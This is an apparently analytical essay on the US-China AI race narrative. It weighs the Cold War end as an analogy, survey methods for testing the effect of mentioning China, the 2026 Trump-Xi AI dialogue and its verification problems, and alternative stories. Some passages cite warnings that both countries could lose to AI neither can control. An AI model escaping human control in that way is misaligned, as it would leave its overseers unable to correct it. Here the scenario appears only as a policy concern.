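The companies that asked for a slowdown in September 2026 still described a race with China, but they drew a different conclusion from it. Some scholars and diplomats want to replace the story of a race. How much that could achieve depends on whether belief in a race drives the competition or only justifies interests that would drive it anyway.

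If the belief is an independent cause, persuading a few people could change policy. A handful of officials gave the 2022 chip controls their focus on AI. If they had taken office thinking that AI would spread slowly, like electricity, the controls might have come later or covered less. Campaigners would do better to reach the next group of such officials before they take office than to advertise to the public. They would also need to hurry, because policies create interests that remain even after people stop holding the beliefs that led to them.

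If the belief is a mediator, meaning that interests drive competition through it, a new story lasts only until those interests restore the old one. Suppose a campaign persuades 30 congressional advisers that a lead in AI would not last, and each year lobbyists win back a fifth of those who still hold that view. After three years, about 15 would still hold it. If lobbyists won back a tenth each year, about 22 would. The campaign therefore needs measures that weaken the lobbying, such as requiring companies that cite China in their lobbying to disclose what they would earn from the policy they want.

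Disclosure may not be enough. In later experiments with the motorcycle lawsuit, Babcock, Loewenstein and their colleagues found that telling participants about self-serving bias did not reduce it, but asking them to list the weaknesses of their own case did. An agency could require officials to write down the best reasons to doubt that a lead would last. Congress could also change the incentives, for example by paying companies for safety testing as well as for speed.

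If belief in a race is a by-product of other incentives, only changing those incentives would change the competition. The family that bought an alarm for the insurance discount would still have bought it if persuaded that burglars were rare. Similarly, American states offered technology firms tax breaks long before anyone cited competition with China, so campaigners could win the argument about the race and still see the same data centres built, with jobs as the justification.

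If the structure of international politics drives the rivalry, agreements that each side can verify matter more than words. A promise from Beijing not to seek dominance would reassure few people in Washington, because a government that did seek dominance would promise the same. But agreements on AI are hard to verify. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and measure its electricity use without learning what its models can do. Rendall and colleagues also mention that advanced AI could help to monitor arms control agreements.

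### How the Cold War ended

Mikhail Gorbachev's "New Thinking" is the best-known case of a new story apparently ending a rivalry. Gorbachev, who became leader of the Soviet Union in 1985, argued that nobody could win a nuclear war, that a country could not make itself safe by frightening its rivals, and that humanity's common interests came before class struggle. In 1988 he announced that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 troops, whatever the West did. The next year he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

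When the Soviet Union stopped competing with the West, it still had thousands of nuclear weapons and one of the world's largest armies, so the military balance does not obviously explain why it stopped. In his 1992 article, Wendt used Gorbachev as an example of how a state can escape a hostile relationship. Gorbachev repeatedly acted as though the West was not an enemy, which took away the West's reasons for treating the Soviet Union as one.

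Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth challenged this account in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000/01), arguing that economic decline explains most of the change. Soviet growth had been slowing since the 1970s, and the country carried a much heavier military burden than the United States. Western companies were also spreading research and production across many countries, and the Soviet bloc was largely shut out of these networks. Brooks and Wohlforth found that even officials with no sympathy for New Thinking, including some in the military, accepted that the country had to reduce its commitments. They treated New Thinking mostly as an intermediate step, in which decline made the new ideas attractive and the ideas then shaped how the country retreated.

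Robert English replied in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (2002) that Soviet decline had left the leadership several options. Many senior officials in 1985 wanted stricter discipline at home and no softening abroad. English argued that they later went along with Gorbachev largely out of deference to the party leader, so their consent is poor evidence that they would have chosen the same policy. He also traced New Thinking to scholars and officials who had been developing it for decades, often through contact with the West.

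The order of events partly supports English. The Soviet economy was stagnant in 1985 but did not collapse until about 1990, after Gorbachev had made most of his important foreign policy decisions. North Korea has been far poorer for decades without abandoning its military ambitions. But Brooks and Wohlforth claimed only that decline made some kind of retreat much more likely, not that it dictated every detail. The two accounts fit together fairly well if decline explains why almost any Soviet leader would have looked for savings, and Gorbachev's ideas explain why he gave up so much and asked for so little in return.

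The case is only mildly encouraging for people who want to change the story about AI. Neither the United States nor China is under the economic pressure that made Soviet officials willing to listen. Gorbachev also ran his country, while most critics of the AI race are outside government.

Chinese leaders probably also see New Thinking as a warning, because the state that adopted it broke up in 1991. Xi Jinping reportedly complained to party officials in 2012 that nobody in the Soviet party had been man enough to resist. An American executive's hope that a lead in AI will bring an "eternal 1991" gives Beijing even less reason to follow Gorbachev's example.

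Words and verification also depended on each other. Soviet leaders had long rejected inspections on their territory as spying. Gorbachev accepted them, which made possible the 1987 treaty banning medium-range missiles. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty, more than two-thirds of them Soviet, while each side's inspectors monitored the other. The inspections gave Americans a reason to trust the treaty even if they did not believe in New Thinking.

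### Does mentioning China change people's minds?

American politicians might drop the race story if voters stopped responding to it. There is little good evidence on how strongly voters respond now.

A Gallup poll of more than 3,000 American adults in spring 2025 found that 80 per cent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. Gallup ran the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, Eric Schmidt's organisation, which urges America to compete harder and had no obvious reason to exaggerate support for rules. But people who accept slower development might still object to falling behind China, and Gallup did not test how answers change when the question mentions that risk.

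To measure the effect of mentioning China, researchers have to give different messages to randomly chosen groups. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe did this in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), a survey of 2,000 Americans. One group read a nationalist argument for staying ahead of China, another read about the dangers of an arms race, a third read an appeal to common humanity, and a control group read none of these. All four groups then said whether America should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that warnings about an arms race need to explain the trade-offs, since people may see no conflict between arming and cooperating. They ran the survey in 2018, before ChatGPT, and asked about military AI and cooperation with China, not domestic regulation, so the size of the effects they found is a poor guide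 to how the China argument affects support for regulation now.

An experiment testing whether mentioning China changes support for regulation would need a large sample. Suppose 70 per cent of people support a safety law when nobody mentions China and 65 per cent when someone does. Researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. In an ordinary poll of 1,000 people split in half, the margin of error on the difference would be nearly six points, larger than the effect.

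The study would also need more than two versions of the question. Almost any objection lowers support for a law, so one group should read about a different cost, such as lost jobs, to show whether the warning about China lowers support more. Another group should read the warning followed by a reply, such as that a lead in AI may not last. If the reply restored most of the lost support, politicians would have less to fear from opposing the race story. Even then, we would not know whether the reply would persuade the officials who write export controls.

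### A summit and a new name

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September 2026, ten days after Trump called fears of AI a hoax. According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), Trump wrote online that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", and Xi said AI should always stay under human control.

The White House then announced that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump prefers this name for AI in general, not only for AI that is far more capable than people. The two governments also promised a Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents.

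China did not use the new name in its own announcements. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the State Council's version, which calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and *Urgent* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, also refers to artificial intelligence. The new name was unlikely to calm the competition anyway, because people who believe the race has a finish line think that finish line is superintelligence.

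The dialogue had already begun when the leaders announced it. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held a first session during trade talks shortly before the summit, which explains why both governments promised a "next" exchange. The White House said that exchange would take place by November, and the Chinese government said it would take place in November.

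On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the talks had not taken place. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

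Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Neither Bessent's account of the meeting nor China's mentions a new session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether officials held the promised round. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the vaguer Chinese account, Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

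The military agreement would be hard to verify. A drone that waits for an officer's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the approval step overnight. States have been tempted to automate such decisions before. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating nuclear launch decisions.

The two governments also did not have to abandon the race story to reach the agreement. In November 2024, while Biden's officials were working to keep China from reaching AGI first, Biden and Xi had made a similar agreement, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

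Meanwhile, the competition continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres. After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He said the agreement on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

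Realists would have expected both governments to agree only to measures that barely reduced their relative power. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy specialist at Cornell, similarly said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI for global competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

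Agreements that require little of either side can still be useful. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the working groups set up at the September summit could help prevent disputes from escalating. A constructivist would add that states learn to see each other differently over many encounters, and that two months is too short to judge. The talks may not last long enough for that learning to happen if they remain part of the trade negotiations, where a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt them.

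### Other stories on offer

The proposed replacements for the race story differ in which parts of it they keep. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), an anthology from Cambridge University, collects several. Verity Harding, who led the project, accepts that countries will inevitably compete over AI, but argues that calling the competition an arms race encourages nationalism and sidelines middle powers such as Britain. Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné, two envoys for the Paris AI summit, don't want to describe AI as a race at all. They want governments to judge AI policy by what it does for the public.

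The Bennett School of Public Policy, which published the anthology, says the race story is powerful less because it is accurate than because believing it can make it true. But in his essay, Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, argues that domestic pressures can keep states in a competition as much as any real geopolitical need. If those pressures come from companies and agencies that profit from the competition, replacing the race metaphor with a better one will not remove them.

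Arbel and Tokson keep the idea of American leadership but drop the idea that the competition has a finish line. They define leadership as making AI that is "genuinely more useful, capable, reliable, and safe". An American politician could adopt this story fairly easily, because it doesn't require saying that China's progress is unimportant. Arbel and Tokson accept that a lead is worth having, as in any globally competitive industry. They suggest that a lasting lead may come from chip design, data centres and electricity. They also want the government to weigh the costs and benefits of AI rules, as it does for medicines and cars.

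Much of this programme resembles what Washington already does. The 2025 Action Plan also promoted data centres and energy, so the new story would mainly change regulation, and even that effect is uncertain. Arbel and Tokson write that the race may put real pressure on laboratories to neglect safety, or may just give them "a convenient alibi". If the race is only an excuse, laboratories that lose it can look for another, such as competition with each other.

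Rendall and colleagues tell a more alarming story, in which the United States and China could both lose to AI that neither can control. This gives each government a selfish reason for restraint, since American caution would protect Americans even if Beijing offered nothing in return. But a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it may also conclude that it must be the first to build it. The warning reduces the incentive to race only if officials also doubt that the winner could keep control.

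### Objections to a calmer story

People who accuse the industry of caring more about whether a story is useful than whether it is true are open to the same charge if they choose their own story for its good effects. If the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a lasting advantage, a government that had accepted a calmer story could be dangerously unprepared. In the Cambridge anthology, the former Japanese foreign minister Kono Taro draws on Japan's experience to warn that middle powers lose influence when they become complacent about new technology. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, although they think knowledge about AI spreads more easily.

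Campaigners can partly answer this objection by making claims that evidence could overturn. "China does not appear to be racing to superintelligence" fairly describes the public evidence in 2026, but it might not in 2028. Campaigners who make this claim should also say what would change their minds, such as Beijing ordering its best laboratories to stop publishing.

A calmer story is also risky if only one side adopts it. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. The Americans kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. With AI, a country may have little room to pause without losing its lead. If the best American models are two or three months ahead and American laboratories pause for six months, Chinese laboratories that carry on could overtake them.

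A government can drop the race story without slowing down much. It could require laboratories to secure their models against theft and test them before release, which would make the country safer whatever China did. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States take safety measures on its own as well as seek joint ones. A pause that would give China the lead is better made through an agreement that both sides can verify.

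People who promote a new story have interests too. A British university published the Cambridge anthology, and several of its contributors come from Britain, France or Japan, countries that would matter more if the world paid less attention to the two superpowers. The Chinese government objects to American export controls, and both it and Nvidia would benefit if a calmer US government relaxed them. None of this shows that the people promoting a new story are wrong or insincere.

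As with the AI companies, we can ask whether political leaders keep to their story when doing so means giving something up. Xi's calls for human control of AI have so far required little of China. They would be much more convincing if he let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. An American president who asked for that would have to be ready to open American data centres to inspectors too.
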